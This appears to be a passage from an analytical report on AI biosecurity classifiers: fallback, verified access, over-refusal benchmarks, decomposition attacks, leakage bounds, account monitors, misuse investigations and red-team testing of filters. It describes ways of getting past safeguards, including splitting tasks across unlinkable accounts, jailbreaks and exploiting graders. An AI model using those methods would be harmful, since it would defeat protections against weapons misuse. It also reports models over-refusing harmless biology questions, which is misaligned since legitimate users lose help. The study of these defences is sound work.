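On 7 August, Anthropic announced a narrower filter. The company had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted internal and external experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users should now get Fable 5's own answers to most questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology, and health professionals should get more help with clinical work.

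Fable 5 still hands over requests that Anthropic considers dual-use, including requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development. The classifier also has a safety margin, so it blocks some requests that are very likely harmless but close to dual-use work. In the bakery example, the new filter would allow questions about why dough rises but would still block questions about the fermentation schedule of any slow-fermented rye loaf.

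The announcement gives no figure for the harmful requests that the classifier misses, before or after the change. Raising the threshold could also have cut fallbacks by 85%, but the classifier would then have missed more harmful requests. Anthropic describes the change as a better classifier, and says it checked that the new version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content. An improvement is plausible, because the old filter blocked so many questions that had nothing to do with weapons. But without a miss rate, outsiders can't tell whether the change reduced protection, or by how much.

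### Choosing what to do after a flag

The simplest responses to a flag are to refuse the request or stop the answer partway through. These give a malicious user the least help, but they also leave a harmless user without a complete answer.

With fallback, a false positive does less harm because the user still gets an answer from a weaker model. An operator can therefore set a lower threshold than it could if every flag led to a refusal. However, if the weaker model can also give useful help with a weapon, it needs a filter of its own.

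Fallback also makes a model harder to evaluate. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, several independent organisations could not fully test Fable 5 because it refused some prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8, the fallback model at launch. When the fallback model answers some of a test's prompts, the score partly measures that weaker model.

An operator can also use a flag to start a review, as OpenAI does, and let the reviewer look at the account's wider activity. Review is slower than blocking, so a user may receive a dangerous answer before anyone looks at it. But a review can support a decision that one score does not justify, such as closing an account.

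With verified access, the operator instead checks the user before any flag occurs. The bakery, for example, could check that a food science student is enrolled. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind vet users for access to advanced capabilities, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals access to Claude Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that are more permissive for biology. The classifier still runs for these users, but Anthropic changes what it blocks.

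OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes verified access as the main safeguard for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a version of GPT-5.5 with additional training for the life sciences. OpenAI trained the model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, and runs no automated monitors that block unsafe answers in real time. It still trained the model to refuse malicious requests when answering would meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon.

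To get access, an organisation has to show that it does legitimate research with public benefit and has good security and oversight. OpenAI also verifies the businesses that apply. After approval, it monitors use with automated classifiers, account information and, in some cases, specialist review. It can restrict or revoke access. A flag can therefore lead to a conversation with a known customer instead of a blocked answer.

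This arrangement depends on the vetting, because no filter would stop the answer if an approved scientist misused the model or someone stole an approved account. OpenAI requires customers to limit access to people who need it and to guard against misuse by insiders. Verification presumably also favours large institutions, since a student or an independent researcher may have no governance process to show.

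### Measuring over-refusal and under-refusal

A system that refuses everything would get a perfect score on a test made only of dangerous requests. Two benchmarks from July 2026 therefore include both requests that a system should answer and requests it should refuse.

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, present 542 prompts written by 15 biologists and other specialists with doctorates. The researchers work at SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that also tested GPT-6 Astra. They divided the prompts into three sets:

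- **Catastrophe Avoidance** (249 prompts): the most dangerous topics, such as how to get around the checks that DNA suppliers make on orders. A model should refuse these for all general users.
- **Biomedical dual-use research** (149 prompts): topics such as detailed methods for engineering viruses. A model should refuse these for the general public but could answer verified researchers.
- **Related Biology** (144 prompts): harmless questions, many of them close to the dangerous topics. A model should always answer these.

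Each of the 52 models received every prompt ten times. A response counted as a refusal if the provider's filter blocked it or if at least two of three grading models classified it as lacking the requested information.

Models refused between 5.6% (DeepSeek-V3.1) and 96.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of the prompts in the first two sets. On the harmless set, most models answered more than 98% of prompts, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%. The questions it wrongly refused were concentrated in the themes nearest to the dangerous topics. The four most cautious models had high overall scores, but a single theme, which the researchers left unnamed for safety reasons, accounted for 42–45% of the dangerous prompts they answered.

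When the researchers tested four models again in July, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the dangerous prompts had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, while GPT-5.5's had fallen from 67.2% to 52.3%. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* attributes the rise to blocks that Google had introduced outside the model. Gemini's score on the harmless prompts barely changed, which suggests that a filter can add protection without many new false positives, at least on direct questions like these.

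Over-refusal looks much worse on BioSecBench-Refusal, the benchmark used in LatchBio's test of open classifiers. Wintermute and colleagues found that refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on its 61 legitimate tasks and from 1% to 62% on its 46 harmful ones, depending on the model and the agent software.

The two benchmarks' results differ largely because they define over-refusal differently. BioTIER's harmless prompts tend to be short and conceptual, and it counts a refusal to explain detailed virus engineering to the general public as correct. BioSecBench-Refusal includes legitimate research that resembles such work among its routine tasks. Blocking a virologist's question could therefore count as a success on BioTIER and a failure on BioSecBench-Refusal. Wintermute and colleagues say the routine tasks measure how strict a system is, and do not claim that a system should accept all of them.

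Both benchmarks measure the model's own refusals as well as blocks by the provider's filters. BioTIER's main scores combine the two, while BioSecBench-Refusal reports them separately. For GPT-5.5, it found that the filter blocked 40% of legitimate tasks and the model refused another 4%. The 4% may understate how cautious the model is, because nobody can see whether it would also have refused the tasks the filter blocked.

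### Biologists' objections and developers' replies

Biologists complain that filters interrupt ordinary work unpredictably. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, who helped build BioSecBench-Refusal, describes his daily experience of using language models for bioengineering as "one of frustration". Another researcher reports that Claude Opus refused to answer a question about the structure of DNA in the same week that it freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses.

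That account, bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), also raises a more serious objection, that a filter can block legitimate users while malicious ones get the same information elsewhere. The researcher and a colleague asked several models about a method for removing human DNA from patients' samples, which makes it easier to identify an infection. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while Opus 5 and four openly available models all answered. The colleague, an expert on the method, scored the best open models' answers at 85% and Opus 5's at 75%. BioTIER also suggests that blocked information is available elsewhere, since DeepSeek-V3.1, whose weights anyone can download, answered 379 of the 398 dangerous prompts. However, the BioTIER researchers did not check whether its answers were correct.

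Developers reply that a filter can't allow everything a vaccine researcher might need without also helping attackers. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, told The Irish Times that the information used to create a bioweapon is also used to create an antidote or a vaccine. Developers also consider missing an attacker worse than wrongly blocking a scientist, because the scientist loses time while a successful attack could kill many people.

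Anthropic argues that its filter still serves a purpose even though open models answer easier questions, because Fable 5 can provide help that people cannot find anywhere else. It cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological or chemical weapons programmes, which access to such a model could accelerate. It also presents the broad filter as temporary and promises scientists more access through verification.

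The strength of each argument depends on how far the guarded model is ahead of the open ones. SecureBio puts the general lead of closed models at about four months, and warns that their safeguards offer little practical security if capable, permissive open models are freely available. On that estimate, a filter mainly delays access to hazardous knowledge. It is easier to justify for the few tasks that only the newest models can do than for questions that a free model already answers well.

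## Decomposition: dangerous projects split into harmless-looking requests

A filter can judge every exchange correctly and still let a whole recipe through if the user asks for it in pieces. Suppose the rival baker never mentions the Millstone. Over a week, he opens four separate conversations and asks:

- which flour makes a dark, dense, sour loaf;
- how much water that flour absorbs;
- how long such a dough can ferment in a cold room;
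- how hot the oven should be for a thick crust.

The filter should allow each answer, because it is ordinary baking advice that home bakers ask for every day. Together the four answers make a recipe, which may be close to the real one if the rival has tasted the Millstone and chosen his questions well.

Decomposition means splitting a forbidden task into requests that each look harmless. When a user scatters a request through one long message, an exchange classifier receives all the fragments. In decomposition, no single conversation contains the recipe, so a better classifier or a lower threshold would not help. A filter that blocked the rival's question about water would also have to block the same question from every home baker.

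*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a benchmark of 253 harmful tasks for AI agents, each split into smaller ones. The researchers showed each piece on its own to three filters, Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard and Granite Guardian, which labelled between 96.5% and 97.3% of the pieces as benign. Most of these labels were correct, since the researchers wanted the pieces to be harmless and used the filters to check that they were. They had also designed the tasks to be easy to split, so the result doesn't show how many dangerous projects can be divided in this way.

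### What a person can infer from permitted answers

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, explain the problem by treating a filter as a rule that checks one text at a time. The rule passes a text if it belongs to a set P of permitted texts and replaces it with a refusal if it does not. But a forbidden text w can be written as

w = S(e₁, e₂, …, e_n)

where each piece e_i belongs to P, and S is the structure, meaning the knowledge of how the pieces fit together. If the user collects the pieces in separate conversations, the filter sees only one piece at a time and never sees S. Shrinking P offers little protection, because any text can be divided further, down to single words or letters that a useful model has to be able to write.

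This argument rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't measure how much a particular set of answers helps. Four of the same researchers proposed a measure a year later. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, compare a person's belief in the correct answer before and after the exchanges. If p is the probability the person gave it before and q the probability afterwards, then

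leakage = q · log(q / p)

Suppose the rival thinks 14 hours is one of four equally likely fermentation times, so p is 0.25. If the model's answers raise this to 0.9, the leakage is about 1.15, using natural logarithms. If they raise it only to 0.3, the leakage is about 0.05. Multiplying by q keeps the measure low when the rival is still unsure. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold, but the first gives a leakage of 1.98 and the second 0.02.

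An operator could try to limit the leakage of every single answer to some small amount ε. Glukhov and colleagues prove that the total expected leakage from k answers is then at most

k · ε + (a term for the dependence between the answers)

The first part grows with every question, so the limit on single answers caps the total only if the operator also limits the number of questions. The second part can be zero, but it can be large when answers complete each other. One answer might say that a very sour loaf ferments ten hours longer than an ordinary one, and another that an ordinary one takes four hours. The rival can't work out the sour loaf's time from either answer alone, but together they give him the 14 hours. A rule applied to each answer separately can't control this second part.

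Keeping the total low makes the model less useful. In the simplest scheme that the paper analyses, the system gives the model's real answer with probability t and otherwise returns an empty reply, where

t = ε / (the largest expected leakage from any single answer)

or 1 if that is smaller. Suppose the operator wants a total leakage of at most 1 over 20 questions, and the dependence term is zero. Then ε is 0.05. If a single answer could leak as much as 1, t is also 0.05, and 19 out of 20 questions get an empty reply. Honest users lose the same share of answers as the rival, because the scheme treats everyone alike.

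A cleverer scheme could do better, but the researchers prove that under any scheme that meets the cap, an honest user can learn a lot only if what she wants to know differs from what the attacker wants to know. A customer asking about the bakery's history might lose nothing, while a food science student studying cold fermentation would lose about as much as the rival.

These proofs show that a guarantee is hard to provide, not that filters are useless. The guarantee has to hold for every possible attacker, whatever they already believe and whatever they ask. To calculate the leakage, an operator would also need a list of the harmful questions to protect, and *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that nobody can know all harmful aims in advance. The bound for many answers also assumes that the system judges each one without the user's history, but an operator can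 keep that history and use it to judge later answers.

Glukhov and colleagues also ran an experiment using multiple-choice biology and chemistry questions from the WMDP benchmark that Llama Guard 3 flagged as unsafe. They used the same filter to screen requests to a large model and its answers. A small model then tried to find the correct options, either with a known jailbreak method or by asking the large model related questions that looked innocent.

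With Mistral 7B as the small model, related questions leaked an average of 0.95 in biology, compared with 0.43 for the jailbreak. They also triggered the filter less often, 0.34 times per attack against 1.15. In chemistry the gap in leakage was smaller, 0.48 against 0.32, and could easily have been due to chance. Answering a multiple-choice question is far easier than completing a project, so the experiment supports the reasoning but is weak evidence of how large the danger is.

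### Who can split the task and join the parts

The attacker has to know which questions to ask and how the answers fit together, or find out. Someone who has never baked wouldn't think to ask about cold fermentation, and might not notice that an answer about water applied to wheat instead of rye. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledged this limitation in 2023. A model that will write any letter of the alphabet doesn't help someone who doesn't already know the text those letters would spell. Decomposition therefore helps an expert with a few gaps in their knowledge more than it helps the novices whom most filters are designed to stop.

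A second language model could supply some of the missing structure. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) assumes an attacker who has a weak model that refuses nothing and a stronger one that refuses dangerous requests. Its test questions are difficult for the weak model, and the strong model consistently refuses them.

In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often such a pair succeeds. They wrote synthetic cyber programming tasks to run only in an isolated test environment. An open 35-billion-parameter model that doesn't refuse requests planned how to split each task, and a protected service answered the separate requests. The pair produced a working program for 262 of 491 tasks (about 53%). The researchers attribute the failures to pieces that didn't work or didn't fit together.

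That rate may be too high for biology. A programmer can run each piece of code and immediately see whether it works, but the rival baker has to bake a loaf, and if it comes out flat, he still doesn't know which of his four answers was wrong.

Splitting a task across separate sessions can also get past the guarded model's own refusals. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) tested nine commercial models on two tasks, a kit for stealing passwords and a simple incendiary weapon. They counted an attack as successful if it obtained at least half of the items on a checklist. Across 1,080 runs, the attack succeeded 18.7% of the time when one message contained all the pieces, 26% when the pieces came one after another in a single conversation, and 37.4% when each went to a new session. Splitting made no meaningful difference for two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4. Experts had divided the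 tasks beforehand, so the figures don't show what a novice could do.

A project is also hard to split if one indispensable piece is dangerous by itself. Suppose the Millstone depends on a starter culture that no other bakery uses. If the filter blocks questions about that culture, the rival can't complete the loaf, however many other answers he collects. Sun and colleagues excluded such projects by admitting a task to their benchmark only if every piece could pass as harmless. The biosecurity experts Anthropic consulted in 2025 said that weapons processes usually contain bottleneck steps. If those steps have few innocent uses, a filter that concentrates on them could stop more projects than these benchmarks suggest.

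### Adding up weak evidence

When every piece is harmless, the operator can still look for a pattern across a conversation or an account. A sequential monitor updates its estimate of the danger with each new request. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = starting odds × r₁ × r₂ × … × r_n

where r_i is the number of times likelier request i is to come from someone assembling the recipe than from anyone else.

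Suppose one user in a million is trying to reconstruct the Millstone, and such a user is twice as likely as any other to ask each of ten questions. If the questions are independent, a user who asks all ten has odds of being such a person that are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times higher, which raises them from one in a million to about one in a thousand.

| Requests seen | Odds multiplied by | Chance that the user is assembling the recipe |
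|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 5 | 32 | 1 in 31,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 in 980 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 1 in 32 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1 in 2 |

One of these requests on its own would not justify any action by a filter. After ten, it is reasonable to run a closer automated check but not to ban the user, because about 999 of every 1,000 users who send that many are innocent.

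The assumption of independence probably exaggerates the result the most. Anyone who asks about rye flour is likely to ask about water next, whether or not they are after the Millstone. If the first question doubles the odds but each of the other nine multiplies them by only 1.2, the ten questions together multiply the odds by about 10 instead of 1,024, and the chance is still only one in 97,000. A monitor that treated the questions as independent would wrongly flag many home bakers.

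The rival can also weaken the evidence by spreading his questions across several accounts. If he asks two questions from each of five accounts, every account stays at one in 250,000. The operator can look for signs that the accounts belong together, such as similar requests or timing, but unrelated users can show the same signs. If he uses several providers, each sees only the questions sent to it, and nobody monitors an open model running on his own computer.

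### Tests of monitors with a memory

Isak and Dressman designed their monitor, Magnet, to record what a user has obtained, regardless of what the user claims to want. Experts first list the components of each harmful project. After every session, the monitor permanently adds the components the user received to the account's record. It flags the account once the record contains a set fraction of any one project's components.

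For the Millstone, the components might be flour, water, time and heat. With the threshold at three-quarters, the rival's third useful answer would trigger a flag. Repeated and unrelated questions don't change the score, so they can't hide the pattern. Isak and Dressman compared three designs on 336 scenarios and found that a design that compressed the user's history did worse when ordinary sessions or deliberate repetition crowded out the relevant sessions.

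Because the marks are permanent, however, a baking school's account would eventually collect marks for all four components, and the operator would need another way to clear it of suspicion. Magnet also depends on experts having listed the right components, and it was designed for an attacker who stays on one account and doesn't adapt to the monitor.

Sun and colleagues studied the opposite case, an attacker whose accounts the operator cannot link. Their main test used 91 of the tasks, which required 365 distinct pieces of functionality, along with 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces. A monitor could block at most 1% of these harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. The researchers tried ten policies. Some used only the current request, others used the history, and one was given perfect information about which piece each request would supply.

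All ten defences either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too many harmless requests. On task families that were new to the defences, attackers succeeded at least 99% of the time on the first attempt and always by the second.

The failure occurs because the operator can't tell whether separate accounts belong to the same person. If four new accounts each asked one question about bread, the operator's records would be identical whether the accounts belonged to four home bakers or to one rival. Sun and colleagues prove that reading the answers or the guarded model's internal states doesn't help, because neither contains any information about who will later combine the answers. An output filter or an activation probe would therefore have the same limitation.

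They also calculate the best that any monitor could do in this situation. If the attacker makes one attempt at each piece and his requests are indistinguishable from harmless ones, the lowest achievable success rate is

1 − B / D

where B is the number of harmless requests that the operator blocks and D is the number it would have to block to stop every task. To stop a task, the operator must block one necessary piece, along with all the harmless requests for that piece. In a simplified version with one harmless request per piece, D is 91 out of 365, so complete protection would block about 25% of the harmless requests. With a limit of 1%, attackers would still succeed about 96% of the time.

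The trade-off is better for the operator if it can recognise honest users. Suppose most people who ask about cold fermentation are long-standing customers, while the rival has to open new accounts. The operator could then refuse the topic to newcomers and inconvenience few honest people. But this protection weakens if the attacker can keep trying. In one experiment, an attacker that adapted to which requests got through succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one that never changed its approach.

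The researchers conclude that operators need more than the text of the requests, such as reliable links between identities, obstacles to creating new ones, or control over how people use the answers. Verified access provides some of this. However, the attacker they assume would be hard to match in practice, because real people reuse payment details, repeat themselves and make other mistakes that connect their accounts.

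### Anthropic's investigations

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) shows how classifier flags and account investigations work together. It covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases of biological research that could support weapons development. A classifier blocked the work in some of these cases, while in others the worrying evidence came from the account and its wider activity.

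| Case | What the classifier did | What the investigation added |
|---|---|---|
| Grant application on the chikungunya virus | Blocked all the associated exchanges | The request came through a platform built to evade Anthropic's regional restrictions |
| Bird flu experiments | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models | The researcher had hidden his or her location and identity |
| Grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | Did not block it | More than a dozen unrelated customers shared the account through a reseller |
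| Collection and design of venom toxins | Largely allowed it | The work belonged to a state-supported programme |
| Redesign of several toxins | Largely allowed it | The user had asked for deliberately vague descriptions of the agents in progress reports |

The chikungunya case, which began with the grant application described in the previous section, shows most clearly how an investigation can find more than a classifier can. The platform behind the request served dozens of life scientists, and its developers had set it to switch automatically to a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days.

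The filter mainly limited the quality of the help the bird flu researcher received. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but only with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these models gave mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design, much less than a stronger model could have provided.

The orthopoxvirus case shows why monitoring by account is unreliable. Unrelated customers shared one account and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days, so a monitor that added up everything the account received would have combined their work. One customer used Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The classifier allowed the application because the proposed work focused on weakening a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen one.

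By design, the classifier allowed most of the toxin work. Anthropic built it to keep novices from making known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects, but these users were scientists working on new compounds that might become medicines or poisons. The company concludes that a classifier alone cannot prevent the harm from such research while preserving its benefits.

Anthropic described all five users as working scientists, withheld their names, and drew no conclusion about their intent. The users' secrecy isn't clear evidence of bad intent either, because Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in some of the places involved, and researchers there with peaceful projects would also have had to hide their location.

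Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable dual-use potential. Because Anthropic chose which institutions to examine, the figure can't be used to estimate how common such work is among all users.

None of the five biological accounts describes a user deliberately splitting a project to get it past the filter, but Anthropic reports that tactic in other fields. A group in Yemen that was developing guided rockets spread its software work over many sessions so that no single session revealed the work's purpose, and the safeguards blocked many but not all of its requests. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building spyware, but the safeguards were less consistent when the user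 divided the work into smaller sessions. The evidence that decomposition works against a deployed system therefore comes mainly from software, where a user can easily test and join the pieces.

Anthropic selected these cases, and outsiders can't check its account of them. It proposes using information about accounts and institutions, and retaining enough data to recognise misuse. This fits its plans for verified access, but it also agrees with what Sun and colleagues found independently. To connect requests over several months, a company has to keep records of them, including those from honest users, and some scientists have good reasons to keep unpublished work private.

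Even complete records of an account would not show every use of its answers, because someone could train another model on them. Anthropic found that a model trained on a more capable model's answers can help with dangerous work in biology, even when few of those answers are about biology.

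## How filters are tested and how strong the evidence is

A bakery could test its filter by paying people to try to extract the Millstone recipe. Developers test filters for weapons information in much the same way. The value of the result depends on who takes part, how long they keep trying, and how much of the recipe they must get for an attempt to count as a success.

### The test procedure

Sharma and colleagues developed the testing procedure that Anthropic has since used in modified form. The developer chooses a fixed set of forbidden questions and pays participants to find a single prompting method that gets the model to answer all of them. Payment rises with the number of questions the model answers. Participants receive a description of the system, and the questions contain no hazardous information.

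Language models do the grading, in four steps:

1. A model without safeguards answers each question.
2. A language model turns those answers into a rubric, a list of the key pieces of information that they usually contain.
3. A grading model counts how many of these pieces appear in a participant's answer, whatever language or format it uses.
4. The answer passes if its score is at least half the average score of the unguarded answers.

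Suppose the Millstone rubric has 16 entries, such as the flour weight and the fermentation time, and unguarded answers contain 12 of them on average. A participant's answer then needs six entries to pass.

Requiring only half the detail makes the test harder for the filter to pass. If nobody can get half the detail, nobody can get all of it. In later tests, Cunningham and colleagues kept this threshold but paid a bonus for answers that reached 75% of the unguarded score.

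However, the score doesn't measure how useful an answer is. The six entries might all be printed on the loaf's label, or they might include the one step the rival baker couldn't work out.

The threshold for success also varies between tests. In their automated tests, Sharma and colleagues required an answer to cover only a quarter of the topics that unguarded answers covered, including at least two harmful ones. A final grading model also had to confirm that the answer addressed the original question. Success rates from different tests therefore can't be compared directly.

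### Errors in the grading

Participants in the first test learned to exploit the grader. They reworded the questions and also got the model to give long, rambling answers, which are likely to mention more of the listed items by chance. Sharma and colleagues concluded that participants had mostly found weaknesses in the grading rather than in the filter.

This conclusion is plausible, but it comes from developers reviewing their own filter's failures. They also acknowledge that the rubrics had trouble separating harmless background knowledge from information someone could act on, which could cause errors in both directions. A rubric can also contain mistakes from the unguarded model. If that model gives the wrong oven temperature, an answer that repeats the mistake scores a point and a correct answer may not.

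Other grading errors hide successful attacks. In a public test in February 2025, Anthropic found that its grading model had refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and about 10% on one question. Rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of all submissions. Most affected participants submitted again, so these refusals probably mattered less than the difficulty of judging how useful an answer is.

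The definition of success drew criticism too. The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had asked for a single universal jailbreak, because a method that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. His objection matters most for an expert who is missing only one step. A later measure partly addresses it. Cunningham and colleagues counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", which they defined as attacks that answered more than five of eight questions with half the detail an unguarded model would give.

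### The first test and its prototype

For the first test, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people from about 800 applicants, and 183 actively participated. The researchers offered up to $15,000 for a method that got the model to answer all ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed, which is more feedback than a real attacker would get.

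Participants submitted 113 reports, and the researchers excluded 28, mostly because they were invalid or addressed the wrong subject. None of the remaining reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded answer, though nine answered more than six. When the researchers required detail similar to an unguarded answer, no report answered more than five. The best participant reached six by combining several reports.

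The often-quoted figure of over 3,000 hours is the low end of an estimate. The researchers counted the periods in which each participant sent queries and set the period length to match the hours that 69 participants reported. Their central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The estimate could be too high if participants overstated their hours.

Sharma and colleagues used the best participant's result to illustrate how much partial success might help an attacker. They assumed a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a long process, and only partial information otherwise. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers on all of ten steps is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. But the test suggests that steps differ greatly in difficulty, since only four reports succeeded on the hardest question and more than 30 on the easiest. An attacker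 could also retry a failed step with another method, so the real protection may be smaller than this calculation implies.

All these results apply to the prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The test therefore showed that a very strict filter can resist a large group of motivated people for a few thousand hours.

### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

The better-known result, that classifiers raised the share of refused attacks from 14% to over 95%, comes from a different kind of test on a later filter, which the participants in the first test never attacked. Sharma and colleagues built this filter from smaller models, expanded its rules on permitted content and limited it to chemical weapons. They tested it on attacks that a program assembled from known techniques. These included 5,681 attempts that used techniques absent from the classifiers' training data, some of them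 designed specifically to get past classifiers.

A fixed test is easy to repeat and lets a developer compare two filters on identical attacks. But its attacks can't change in response to the filter, while a real attacker sees which requests fail and tries something else. The average attack success rate with the classifiers was 4.4%. If each new attempt at a question independently had that chance of success, 50 attempts would give about an 89% chance of at least one success.

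An average also doesn't show whether the successes come from many methods that each work occasionally or from one method that works every time, which would be a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues checked for this and found that no single transformation in their set got answers to all ten questions.

Old attacks can make a new filter look better than it is. The researchers replayed a sample of the prompts from the first test against several systems. Refusal training alone let about 14% succeed, adding an input classifier reduced this to 2%, and also adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. A newer version of the classifiers did better still while refusing about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. But the participants had written these prompts against the prototype, so nobody had yet looked for the newer version's weaknesses. Even a model without safeguards gave a passing answer only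 16% of the time, probably because many participants had changed the meaning of the question.

Cunningham and colleagues reached the same view after several rounds of development. They advise developers to keep testing with people, because a team that relies only on synthetic tests can end up fitting its filter to those tests.

### The public demonstration

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to get past its classifiers. Participants had to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, in order. According to Anthropic, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats.

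Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak. A second participant's method was borderline because it needed parts of the answer as input for the last question and substantial changes for some others. The other two got detailed answers to every question, but their methods didn't meet the definition of a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. In a later summary of the research, Anthropic wrote that the universal jailbreak came from a bug bounty, but its 2025 announcement places it in this demonstration.

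The defence did worse than in the first test, for several possible reasons. The demonstration filter was probably less strict than the prototype. It covered chemical weapons, as the later classifier did, though Anthropic doesn't say the two were identical. Participants also got an immediate verdict on each answer, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions to find out whether they worked.

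Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week so that participants could study a fixed target. In normal use, it could investigate accounts that repeatedly trigger the filter and then retrain the classifiers. The demonstration therefore measured how long a filter lasts without updates against many people who get good feedback on their attempts.

The difference between one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours and none in 3,000 or 4,700 hours could be chance. Four people passed every question, which is stronger evidence that this filter was easier to beat, although their test had eight questions instead of ten.

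### Four systems compared

Cunningham and colleagues ran similar tests on four designs: the earlier pair of input and output classifiers, the exchange classifier, a cascade of two classifiers, and the final cascade that begins with an activation probe. They counted each attack that met the definition of a high-risk vulnerability and divided the total by the number of queries participants sent.

With so few vulnerabilities, chance has a large effect on these rates. If vulnerabilities turn up independently at a constant rate, the number found in a test follows a Poisson distribution:

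P(n) = μⁿ · e^(−μ) / n!

where n is the number found and μ is the number expected, which equals the rate times the number of attempts. The table gives each rate with its exact 95% Poisson interval, the range of underlying rates that are reasonably compatible with the count.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per million | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0–32.0 |
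| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1–32.0 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9–20.5 |
| Cascade with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1–28.1 |

The final system has the lowest measured rate, and Cunningham and colleagues call it the most robust of the four, but the counts support that ranking only weakly. Participants found 14 vulnerabilities in the first and last systems combined, and the last system received 22% of the attempts on the two. If the two were equally strong, each vulnerability would have a 22% chance of being in the last system, and the chance of finding at most one of the 14 there would be about 15%. The same calculation gives about 25% for the exchange classifier against the original pair, and 11% for the cascade of two classifiers.

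The evidence is somewhat better for the three newer systems as a group. They had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the old rate. If all the systems were equally strong, a result at least this favourable to the newer ones would occur about 4.5% of the time. The lower rate probably reflects a real improvement, particularly since the researchers designed the newer systems to fix known weaknesses. But the counts do not show which of the three is best. If the final cascade were no stronger than the one before it, it would still have one vulnerability or none about half the time.

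The true uncertainty is larger than these intervals suggest, because the attempts were not independent. One participant may send thousands of messages to refine a single idea. The tests also differed from each other:

- The classifiers guarded different models: Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the first test, Claude Opus 4 in the next two and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the last.
- Before the third test, the researchers replaced four of the eight questions and raised the top reward to $35,000.
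- From then on, they also gave participants sample questions with rubrics, which should have helped the attackers.
- Participants no longer used up credits when they sent queries. This may have led them to send more queries per idea, which would lower the measured rate even if the filter were no stronger.

Counts of universal jailbreaks are smaller still. In the original pair, participants found four that got answers to every question with half the detail an unguarded model would give. They reported that these took 27 hours on average. They found one in the exchange classifier after 100 hours, and none in the final system after an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. At the original pair's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 1.1 universal jailbreaks on average, and none about 32% of the time. Finding none in the final system is therefore encouraging, but it could easily have happened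 by chance.

For the cascade of two classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues make a more limited claim. No single attack from the bounty programme answered every question in as much detail as an unguarded model, which is a harder standard for an attack to meet than half the detail. A footnote adds that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for this system, using substantial effort and automated tools, so the bounty missed attacks that existed. The paper includes no similar account of expert attacks on the final system, so that system's clean result may partly reflect who tested it.

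### General harm and specialised knowledge

Many developers, including the HaloGuard 2.0 and Shieldstral teams, instead report an F1 score on public benchmarks of general harm. A filter can score well on these benchmarks but do badly on weapons content, because that content makes up only a small part of them.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 harmful answers, of which 20 concern chemical or biological weapons. A filter that catches 900 of the 1,000, including all 20 about weapons, and wrongly flags 159 safe answers has an F1 score of about 87. If it missed those 20 as well, its score would fall only to about 86. Someone comparing two filters by F1 score would hardly notice that difference, although one of them might be useless for screening answers about weapons.

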